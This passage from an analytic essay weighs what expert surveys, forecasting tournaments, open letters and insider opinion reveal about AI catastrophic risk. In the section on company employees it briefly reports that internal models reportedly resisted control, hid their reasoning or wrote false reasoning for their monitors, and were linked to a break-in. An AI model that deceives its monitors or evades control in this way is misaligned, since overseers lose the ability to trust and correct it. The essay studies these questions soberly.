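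The result therefore depends on which group was more open to persuasion. One commenter on the project argued that it was the sceptics, because a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2%, whereas people who work on AI safety would have to accept that their work matters much less than they thought. Another pointed out that the concerned group had the harder task, because it had to explain why the future will differ from the past, which takes a longer argument. The first commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so needing one is a bad sign. That is a fair reason to start with a low probability, but a reader who has done so and then judged each step would be double counting if she also marked the argument down for its length.

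The organisers picked these sceptics because they were sceptical, so their low starting figures are not evidence that the risk is low. Their refusal to change those figures is some evidence, especially because the tournament's superforecasters had not changed theirs much either. But the 11 sceptics all start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, which makes them a little like the chicken sexers who all use one method. The concerned participants probably had a good deal in common too, since Open Philanthropy staff and people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had recommended them. The collaboration was therefore closer to a disagreement between two ways of thinking than to one among 22 people.

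For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. A whole group can therefore keep its view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs first.

People seldom switch sides in disputes on other subjects either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. So a failure to converge on AI risk is weaker evidence against either side than it would be if adversarial collaboration usually settled disagreements.

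### How the forecasts have turned out

Some of the tournament's predictions came due in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for 38 of its 172 questions, on subjects from AI to green hydrogen. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

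Those rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow processes. The assumption of slow change did badly on AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

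Longterm Wiki concludes that the experts were two and a half times as accurate and deserve more weight on questions about AI. The four results favour the experts, but how strongly depends on how independent the results are. If they were fully independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' expectations by about 65 to 1. But all four results followed from the same rapid progress, and if they amount to a single test, the ratio is between 2 and 4.

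Even the larger figure would be evidence mainly about step 1. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, and still disagreed about catastrophe by a factor of more than 150. The Institute also found no link between accuracy on the resolved questions and opinions about risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither clearly more worried nor clearly less worried than the least accurate quarter. The short-term record therefore does little to help a reader choose between the two groups' long-term views, though more questions will resolve in 2030.

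Forecasters have since done better at predicting AI over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was close on most of the tests it covered. On extremely hard mathematical problems, for example, the forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. But on a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Early results in *Introducing LEAP* show that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast and how large these effects will be.

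In February 2026 the Institute published results on when AI would overtake superforecasters, and it later announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in human forecasters, but its point about old forecasts is reasonable. If AI models do become better forecasters than people, their verdicts on the argument for AI risk will be worth having, but they will hardly be independent, since the models have learned from what people wrote about it.

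### Surveys of AI researchers

The reviews and tournaments involved small groups. Far more people have answered surveys, but most of them may never have studied the argument.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers was the largest of its kind up to then. The 1,321 people who answered one version of its question about extinction or similarly permanent loss of human power gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, a minority with high estimates pulled the mean well above the median. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If the people who answered are typical, a sample of 1,321 is enough to estimate such a share to within about three percentage points. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would not improve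 the researchers' evidence about AI risk.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a much broader set of dangers. For the study, 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if AI development carried on as usual. With practical precautions, they still put five above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and the concentration of power.

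These figures are higher than the median of 5%, but they also cover less severe outcomes. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's step 4. Someone could expect several such disasters and still think humanity will keep control of AI. The study also used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and normally sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This can correct careless mistakes, but it makes the final answers less independent.

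Field's survey is more useful here because he asked people what they knew as well as what they thought. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, 33% had never heard of the AI alignment problem (the problem of making AI pursue what people want) or knew it only by name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

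People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Part of this correlation may come from the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample, who knew the concepts well and were much more worried than everyone else.

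The number of endorsers in the survey also depends heavily on the question. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

### Whether study causes concern or concern causes study

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. If so, the arguments tend to persuade people who study them. But people who were already worried may be more likely to study them.

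A single survey can't distinguish these explanations. Imagine 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom have studied the argument. Of those 200, 120 are worried, compared with 160 of the other 800. Perhaps the 200 were ordinary researchers, of whom only 40 were worried at first, and the argument won over another 80. Or perhaps 280 of the 1,000 were worried all along, 120 of them went on to study the argument, along with 80 of the unworried, and nobody changed their mind. The survey results would be identical. (People who have studied astrology in depth are more likely than others to believe in it, and few outsiders take that as a point in its favour.)

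Experiments can separate the two. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past this part of the survey, and five minutes of reading is a weak test of an argument that Carlsmith takes a whole report to make.

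*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a clearer change. Soares, the most pessimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, audience members chose a probability range for extinction or a similar loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

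| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This is the pattern a persuasive argument should produce, because newcomers have the most to learn from it, while people who have already taken it into account should hardly move when they hear it again. The fall among experts came from two people, so it means little. Some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the second survey came straight after the talk, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which is evidence that the event raised people's estimates but not that the higher estimates are right.

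Before the talk, people who knew the argument well were no more worried than those who knew it only a little. The apparent conflict with Field's result could come from who attended. Everyone had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, some presumably because they knew the subject and others because they were worried. Looking only at attendees could therefore hide a link between knowledge and worry that exists among people in general.

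When Gates contacted the interviewed researchers five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They did not necessarily come to endorse the argument, though, and people are not always good at saying what changed their minds.

If the best-informed people are the most worried, persuasion and self-selection probably both contribute. The argument can persuade newcomers, at least for an evening, so self-selection is unlikely to be the full explanation. But it did not persuade the superforecasters, who spent far longer on it, so we can't assume that the best-informed people became worried by studying the argument.

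### Counting the people who were not persuaded

Even if an argument for AI risk persuades people, that is evidence for it only if a bad argument would have persuaded fewer. Suppose good arguments persuade 30% of readers and bad ones 10%. A hundred endorsers could then come from about 333 readers of a good argument or 1,000 readers of a bad one. Someone who thinks both audience sizes are equally likely, whatever the argument's quality, learns almost nothing from the number of endorsers alone.

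She would learn much more from the share of readers who accept the argument. If readers judge it separately, each acceptance multiplies the odds that it is good by 3 (30% divided by 10%), and each rejection multiplies them by 7/9 (70% divided by 90%). Three acceptances among ten readers therefore favour a good argument by about 4.6 to 1, while one acceptance among ten favours a bad one by about 3.2 to 1. With these figures, the evidence is neutral when about 19% of readers accept. So if readers are cautious, their combined verdicts can be evidence for an argument even when most of them reject it.

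Counts of how many people accept an argument often miss those who gave up on it partway through. *But have they engaged with the arguments?*, a discussion of an essay by Philip Trammell, is about people who lose interest in a long argument as soon as one step fails to convince them. Suppose a fifth of the remaining readers drop out at each of six steps, however good the argument is. Of 1,000 people who start, 262 reach the end, and all of them accept the argument. They can truthfully say that everyone who has engaged with the whole argument accepts it, and that its critics have not read it properly. One participant in the discussion accepts that poor criticism of an argument is some evidence for it, but thinks this kind of selection is so hard to remove that readers can learn only a limited amount from poor criticism.

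Selection affects arguments as well as people. If one community pays people to develop the case for AI risk and nobody pays people to develop the case against it, the published arguments will make the question look more one-sided than it is. A defender of the case for AI risk has replied that many people have looked for arguments against it, though less carefully. Both points could be right, in which case the best objections may be ones nobody has fully worked out yet.

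The 2023 statement on extinction risk has hundreds of signatures, but they don't show how many people read it and decided not to sign. In surveys that used the same sentence, agreement depended heavily on who was asked. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with it, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Among people who came to hear Soares speak, 93% agreed before he began.

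Carlsmith's reviewers are a better sample in this respect, because Open Philanthropy asked them to judge the whole report and published low estimates along with high ones. If accepting the argument means giving at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, eight of the twelve reviewers accept it. Five accept it if the threshold is 5%, and four if it is 10%.

To interpret five out of twelve, a reader would also have to know how often such people give at least 5% to comparable good arguments, and how often to bad ones. If the rates were 50% for good arguments and 20% for bad ones, this result would be about 3.6 times as likely if the argument were good. If the rates were 50% and 40%, the result would be slight evidence against the argument. A test on old arguments could supply these rates if it included both sound and flawed ones.

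## Endorsers who have evidence that the shared argument lacks

Carlsmith's reviewers and most of the forecasters worked from material that any reader can study. Some endorsers have evidence beyond that material. They may have seen unpublished test results, or have a feel for AI systems that they can't put into words. They may accept a different argument for the same conclusion, or have spent years looking for a mistake in the shared one without finding it. Their opinions are therefore further evidence, even for a reader who has already assessed the shared argument.

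Such evidence can also raise the reader's estimate above the 31% limit in the running example, where she started at 10% and could go no higher than 31% however many judges of the shared evidence agreed with her. Suppose she has reached 31%, and a company then tests a new model in secret. Such tests go badly 60% of the time if AI poses a serious risk and 30% of the time if it doesn't. An employee who sees the result becomes worried in 90% of the cases where the test went badly and 20% of those where it went well. If the reader learns only that the employee is worried, she should raise her estimate to 40%.

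### What company employees have seen

In the November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

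OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even if it loses by doing so. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute the sources' account of the tests.

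Those tests are relevant to steps 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument, about which most readers can only guess. But an outsider doesn't know what the researchers told the models to do or how often the models misbehaved, and both matter a good deal. One researcher in the article describes no test, but says that if companies make models smarter than people, the models will be able to trick people. That claim is part of the shared argument, so a reader who has judged the argument has already taken it into account.

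Some of what the employees know is also public. Mills mentions that unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. To the extent that the employees' fears rest on such events, a reader who follows the news should not treat those fears as additional evidence.

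The number of worried sources is a poor guide to how alarming the test results were. Suppose 1,000 employees know the results, and 600 of them would be worried if the results were alarming but only 100 if they were mild. A reporter looking for worried employees could find two dozen either way. If she instead picked 20 at random and 12 were worried, she could be almost certain the results were alarming. The phrase "many employees" doesn't give the share who are worried. Even a large share would be weaker evidence than it seems if everyone had seen the same few tests, because those tests could be misleading.

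Employees who call their own company's product unsafe may be risking their jobs and the value of their shares, so they are probably sincere. But worry about AI is acceptable at these companies. Mills notes that OpenAI's chief executive publicly praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, so their employees risked little by signing.

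Warning that a model is too powerful to release also advertises the model. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, suspected industry leaders of a related motive, because the regulations those leaders proposed would further entrench their own power. Such motives could explain some of what executives say, but they don't explain as well why several employees complained to Mills that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are.

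Workplace culture is harder to allow for. Someone who joined Anthropic because she feared AI had that fear before she saw any internal test results, and her colleagues may have strengthened it. It would help to know how many employees became more worried after seeing the results. Mills says that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers, which suggests that some changed their minds, though mainly about what AI can do.

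The article also contains evidence for and against step 5. A company that holds back a model it can't control is correcting a problem, as the optimists predicted. But if the employees are right to fear that executives will choose profits over safety, the correction may not last.

### When private results become public

An endorsement based on private evidence is less informative once that evidence is published. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents its first public analysis of two years of results, partly to promote a shared understanding among governments, industry and the public. Before then, a tester's opinion could carry information that outsiders could not get elsewhere. Anyone who reads the published results now has much of that information directly.

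In the earlier example, the reader moved from 31% to 40% because an employee was worried. If the company then publishes the test result and the test went badly, she should move to 47%. The employee's worry adds nothing further, since it was only evidence about the result. If the test went well, she should fall to 20%, even if the employee is as worried as before.

A tester may still know things that the published report leaves out, such as how hard it was to get a model to behave as intended. But the more a company or institute publishes, the less weight someone who has read it all should give to its staff's opinions.

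### Expertise that people can't write down

An engineer's sense that something is wrong with a training run can be good evidence even if she can't say why. Suppose she is suspicious of 20 runs out of 100, and 15 of those later produce a system that misbehaves, compared with 10 of the other 80. The chance that a run will go wrong is 25% before anyone asks her, 75% if she is suspicious, and 12.5% if she isn't. Others can work this out without knowing her reasons, but only if someone has recorded her judgments and how the runs turned out.

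Several people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* cite their experience. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, has worked in AI for a decade and writes that its progress keeps surprising her, no matter how often she updates her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, calls the recent pace a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI systems can do.

These comments are evidence of fast progress, but they are a poor reason to trust the signers' intuitions. Someone whom progress has repeatedly surprised in the same direction has not had a reliable sense of its speed. A reader could do as well by extending the trend in published measures of progress. Another signer, Dawn Song of Meta, refers to two tests of whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Others can examine these tests, so this part of her case does not rest on tacit knowledge.

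Intuition develops best where people get quick and frequent feedback, which is another reason to trust engineers' intuition more on step 3 than on step 5.

### Other arguments for the same conclusion

An endorser may also have been persuaded by something other than Carlsmith's six steps. Most of the ten arguments AI Impacts lists describe a route to catastrophe. The table covers six of them, and its last column roughly classifies how far each one depends on AI having goals that nobody intended. Many critics attack the shared argument on this point.

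| Argument | Route to catastrophe | Needs AI with unintended goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems gain power and pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Yes |
| Second species | AI comes to dominate people as people dominate other animals | Probably |
| Inferiority | People leave most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Not necessarily |
| Speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | No |
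| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to impose a future that others would find terrible | No |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | No |

A reader who agrees with Thorstad that the usefulness of power doesn't make AI likely to seize it will find the first argument weaker. But her objection doesn't affect the last argument, in which people do the harm, and an endorser who relies on that argument may have noticed a danger she has overlooked. AI Impacts lists two counterarguments to the last argument, that people might not use a catastrophic technology just because it exists and that technologies capable of causing extinction might not be feasible soon.

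Still, all six routes depend on AI becoming very capable. Suppose the chance of that is 60%, and each of ten arguments also needs its own premise, which has a 30% chance of being true, independent of the others. Each argument then has an 18% chance that all its premises are true. If the arguments were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 86%. Because they share a premise, it is 58%, and a hundred more such arguments could not raise it above 60%. A participant in the discussion of AI Impacts' list similarly objected to asking people for a likelihood ratio for each argument, because the ratios are not conditionally independent.

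Well-known converts also give reasons that mix shared and separate premises. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, both became much more worried around 2023. Hinton said then that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Bengio also came to expect it much sooner. These changes of mind concern step 1, and anyone could try the systems that prompted them. A conversion is usually stronger evidence than a long-held opinion, but a reader who has already taken the progress of AI into account has most of the evidence that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds.

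Bengio's worries extend beyond the shared argument. AI Impacts names him among those who have favourably discussed the argument from catastrophic tools. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that AI could harm people through either misalignment or malicious use. A reader who has judged only the six steps of the shared argument can learn from this that another argument is worth reading. Once she has read it, Bengio's acceptance of it should count for much less, as should his acceptance of the shared argument.

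(Some endorsers' reasons are on nobody's list. One person who commented on the ten arguments was concerned about AI but thought that none of them explained why very well.)

### What a signature affirms

People sign the same public statement for very different reasons. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no argument or probability. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%, and so could someone who mainly feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus.

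The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but in June 2023 he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as putting AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and said he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He also agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's guess that most signers think runaway AI is some way off and would take a significant scientific advance. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact. Confirming who signed in this way doesn't establish what the signers believe.

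Schneier was not unusual among signers of such documents. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) contacted early signers of a different open letter, which in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Most of those who replied did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope of a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line, and another signer hadn't read the whole letter. Many signed to get the attention of regulators or the public, and their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Only 37 of the 143 people contacted contributed, so the proportions are uncertain, but the examples show that signing a letter doesn't establish that someone accepts its text, let alone a particular argument behind it.

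The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do this safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025, and the statement has since gathered more than 70,000 signatures. Its preamble mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties as well as extinction. The requirement for public support also means someone could sign because she thinks the public should decide, even if she expects superintelligence to be safe.

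The reasons Hardin quotes vary accordingly. The actor Stephen Fry fears a power that people could neither understand nor control. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, also an actor, objects to AI that grooms children and makes money from advertisements. Mark Beall argues that people would be imprudent to ignore AI researchers who warn of extinction. Beall's signature is partly a response to the researchers' opinions, so a reader who has already counted those opinions should give it little extra weight.

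News reports can make a signature an even less reliable guide to what the signer believes. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is about *Pacing the Frontier*, but that letter asks for the means to slow down later and, as Stan points out, doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

Organisers of both the extinction and superintelligence statements said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many people share these concerns. That aim is sensible if experts have kept quiet for fear of ridicule, because the signatures may then correct a false impression that hardly anyone is worried. This correction is useful even to readers who can't learn from the signatures why people are worried.

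### Looking for a flaw and not finding one

An endorser who has tried hard to refute an argument and failed has some evidence for it beyond the argument itself. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the shared argument has a fatal flaw. Twenty people examine it independently, and each would have a 10% chance of finding the flaw if there were one. The chance that all of them would miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In 1,000 such cases, 400 arguments would have a fatal flaw, and everyone would miss it in about 49 of them. The other 600 arguments would have none. So if nobody finds a fatal flaw, the chance that there is one falls from 40% to about 7.5% (49 out of 649).

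The effect is large even though each examiner misses nine flaws out of ten. It applies only to the quality of the argument, since an argument without flaws can still rest on misleading evidence.

The calculation fits AI risk poorly, most obviously because people have published objections. Thorstad thinks he has found a serious gap, and several of Carlsmith's other reviewers rejected important steps. A better calculation would allow for false alarms. It might assume that an examiner reports a fatal flaw 15% of the time if the argument has one and 5% of the time if it doesn't.

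| Examiners out of 20 who report a fatal flaw | Chance that the argument has one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 73% |

Two or three objectors are enough to cancel the reassurance from everyone else. But the reader learns more by reading their objections and deciding whether the flaws are real than by counting the objectors.

Many disagreements about AI risk aren't about fatal flaws. Lifland gave step 3 a probability of 75% and Garfinkel gave it 15%, and neither figure is a clear error that an examiner could point to. Not every endorser has looked for a fatal flaw, either. Someone who read the report once and found it convincing is not an examiner in the sense the calculation requires. A community may also be a bad place to look for flaws. One critic of AI Impacts' list thought its counterarguments were consistently weak, as though its compilers hadn't been talking to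 good critics, but found it hard to compare the two sides from inside a community devoted to promoting the arguments.

### Why examiners should differ

People with similar training may also miss the same flaws. Suppose half of all fatal flaws are of a kind that nobody in the group would notice, and each examiner has a 20% chance of finding any other fatal flaw. On average, each examiner still finds 10% of fatal flaws. But if twenty examiners find nothing, the chance of a fatal flaw falls only from 40% to about 25%, and a thousand more would hardly lower it further.

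In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén calls experts *autonomous* to the extent that other experts' acceptance of a claim doesn't directly influence their own. Autonomous experts may still learn each other's arguments, as long as they assess them for themselves. Their private beliefs can also take their colleagues' views into account. A doctor giving a second opinion, for example, can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report what the symptoms suggest, even if that diagnosis affects what she believes. Surveys about AI risk could likewise ask people what they would conclude from the argument alone.

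Dellsén offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence, other things being equal. He measures dependence by dividing the probability that all the experts accept a claim by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. The result is 1 if they are independent and higher if they tend to agree. He compares two groups whose members are individually equally likely to accept the claim, and assumes that both groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously when it is true. The more dependent group accepts it unanimously more often overall, so all of its extra agreement must occur when the claim is false.

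Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that Dellsén's conclusion depends entirely on this second assumption. Suppose 500 of 1,000 claims are true, and two autonomous experts both accept 250 true claims and 50 false ones, so that 83% of the claims they agree on are true. A more dependent pair agrees on 350 claims. On Dellsén's assumption, 250 of these are true, or only 71%. But one could equally assume that both pairs agree on 50 false claims, in which case the dependent pair agrees on 300 true ones, or 86%. Probability theory alone can't settle which assumption is correct.

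The objection succeeds, and Wright replaces the proof with a claim about how groups reason. He thinks a group is less likely to accept a false claim if it examines the claim from a larger number of relevant points of view, which he calls *critical triangulation*. Autonomy helps because an expert who defers to a colleague doesn't use her own knowledge to look for errors. But ten identical experts who each decide autonomously have only checked the same evidence ten times. Wright suggests that a central-bank economist, an experimental economist and a sociologist would together be less likely to accept a false claim about unemployment than three economists from the same central bank. He admits that other mechanisms could sometimes outweigh this one.

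In the example of the shared blind spot, replacing ten of the twenty engineers with historians would help if the historians' blind spots were unrelated to the engineers'. If all twenty people then found no flaw, the chance of a fatal one would fall to 17% instead of 25%. So a careful historian or biologist who endorses the argument may add more evidence than another employee of an AI company, even if she knows less about AI. But she has to know enough to follow the argument, or her failure to find a flaw isn't evidence that there is none.

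### Sceptics with technical experience

Sceptics can also have evidence beyond the shared argument. Some of Mills's insiders think the problems with unreleased models are fixable, and they may have seen the same tests as their alarmed colleagues, as well as attempted fixes that outsiders don't know about. A sceptical professor doesn't have this access, and his own experience may be with systems well behind the ones that worry the employees.

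Long experience is also only a partial reason to trust sceptics. A participant in the discussion of AI Impacts' list argues that AI experts have a terrible record because most of them dismissed AI with general human abilities. The participant adds that a few years earlier one could have cited a near-consensus of experts against the risk. If so, those experts underestimated the pace of progress, as the surprised signers at Google did. That error doesn't discredit what they know about how training works or why systems fail.

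Some apparent sceptics are arguing for a different conclusion. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan ask whether extinction from AI is as pressing as the pandemic, the threat of nuclear war and climate change. Someone could accept all six of Carlsmith's steps and still think, as they do, that other problems are more urgent. So neither signing the extinction statement nor refusing to sign it shows whether someone accepts the shared argument.

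Sceptics also report failed searches, usually for a plausible way that AI could cause extinction. *Existential Risk?*, a 2023 letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, responds to the extinction statement with "I don't get it", although Ng respects many of the scientists who signed. How much his failure to find a route should count depends on how likely he was to find one if it existed. Suppose he had a 30% chance, and would never mistake a harmless scenario for a real route. A reader who thought it 31% likely that a route exists should then lower her estimate to about 24%. If his chance was only 5%, because a real catastrophe would depend on abilities that nobody has yet seen, she should lower it only to 30%.

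Endorsers often make that last point, arguing that a system smarter than people would find routes that people can't foresee. This is a fair reason to discount the sceptics' failed search. But endorsers could argue the same if no such route existed, so their argument isn't evidence for the risk.
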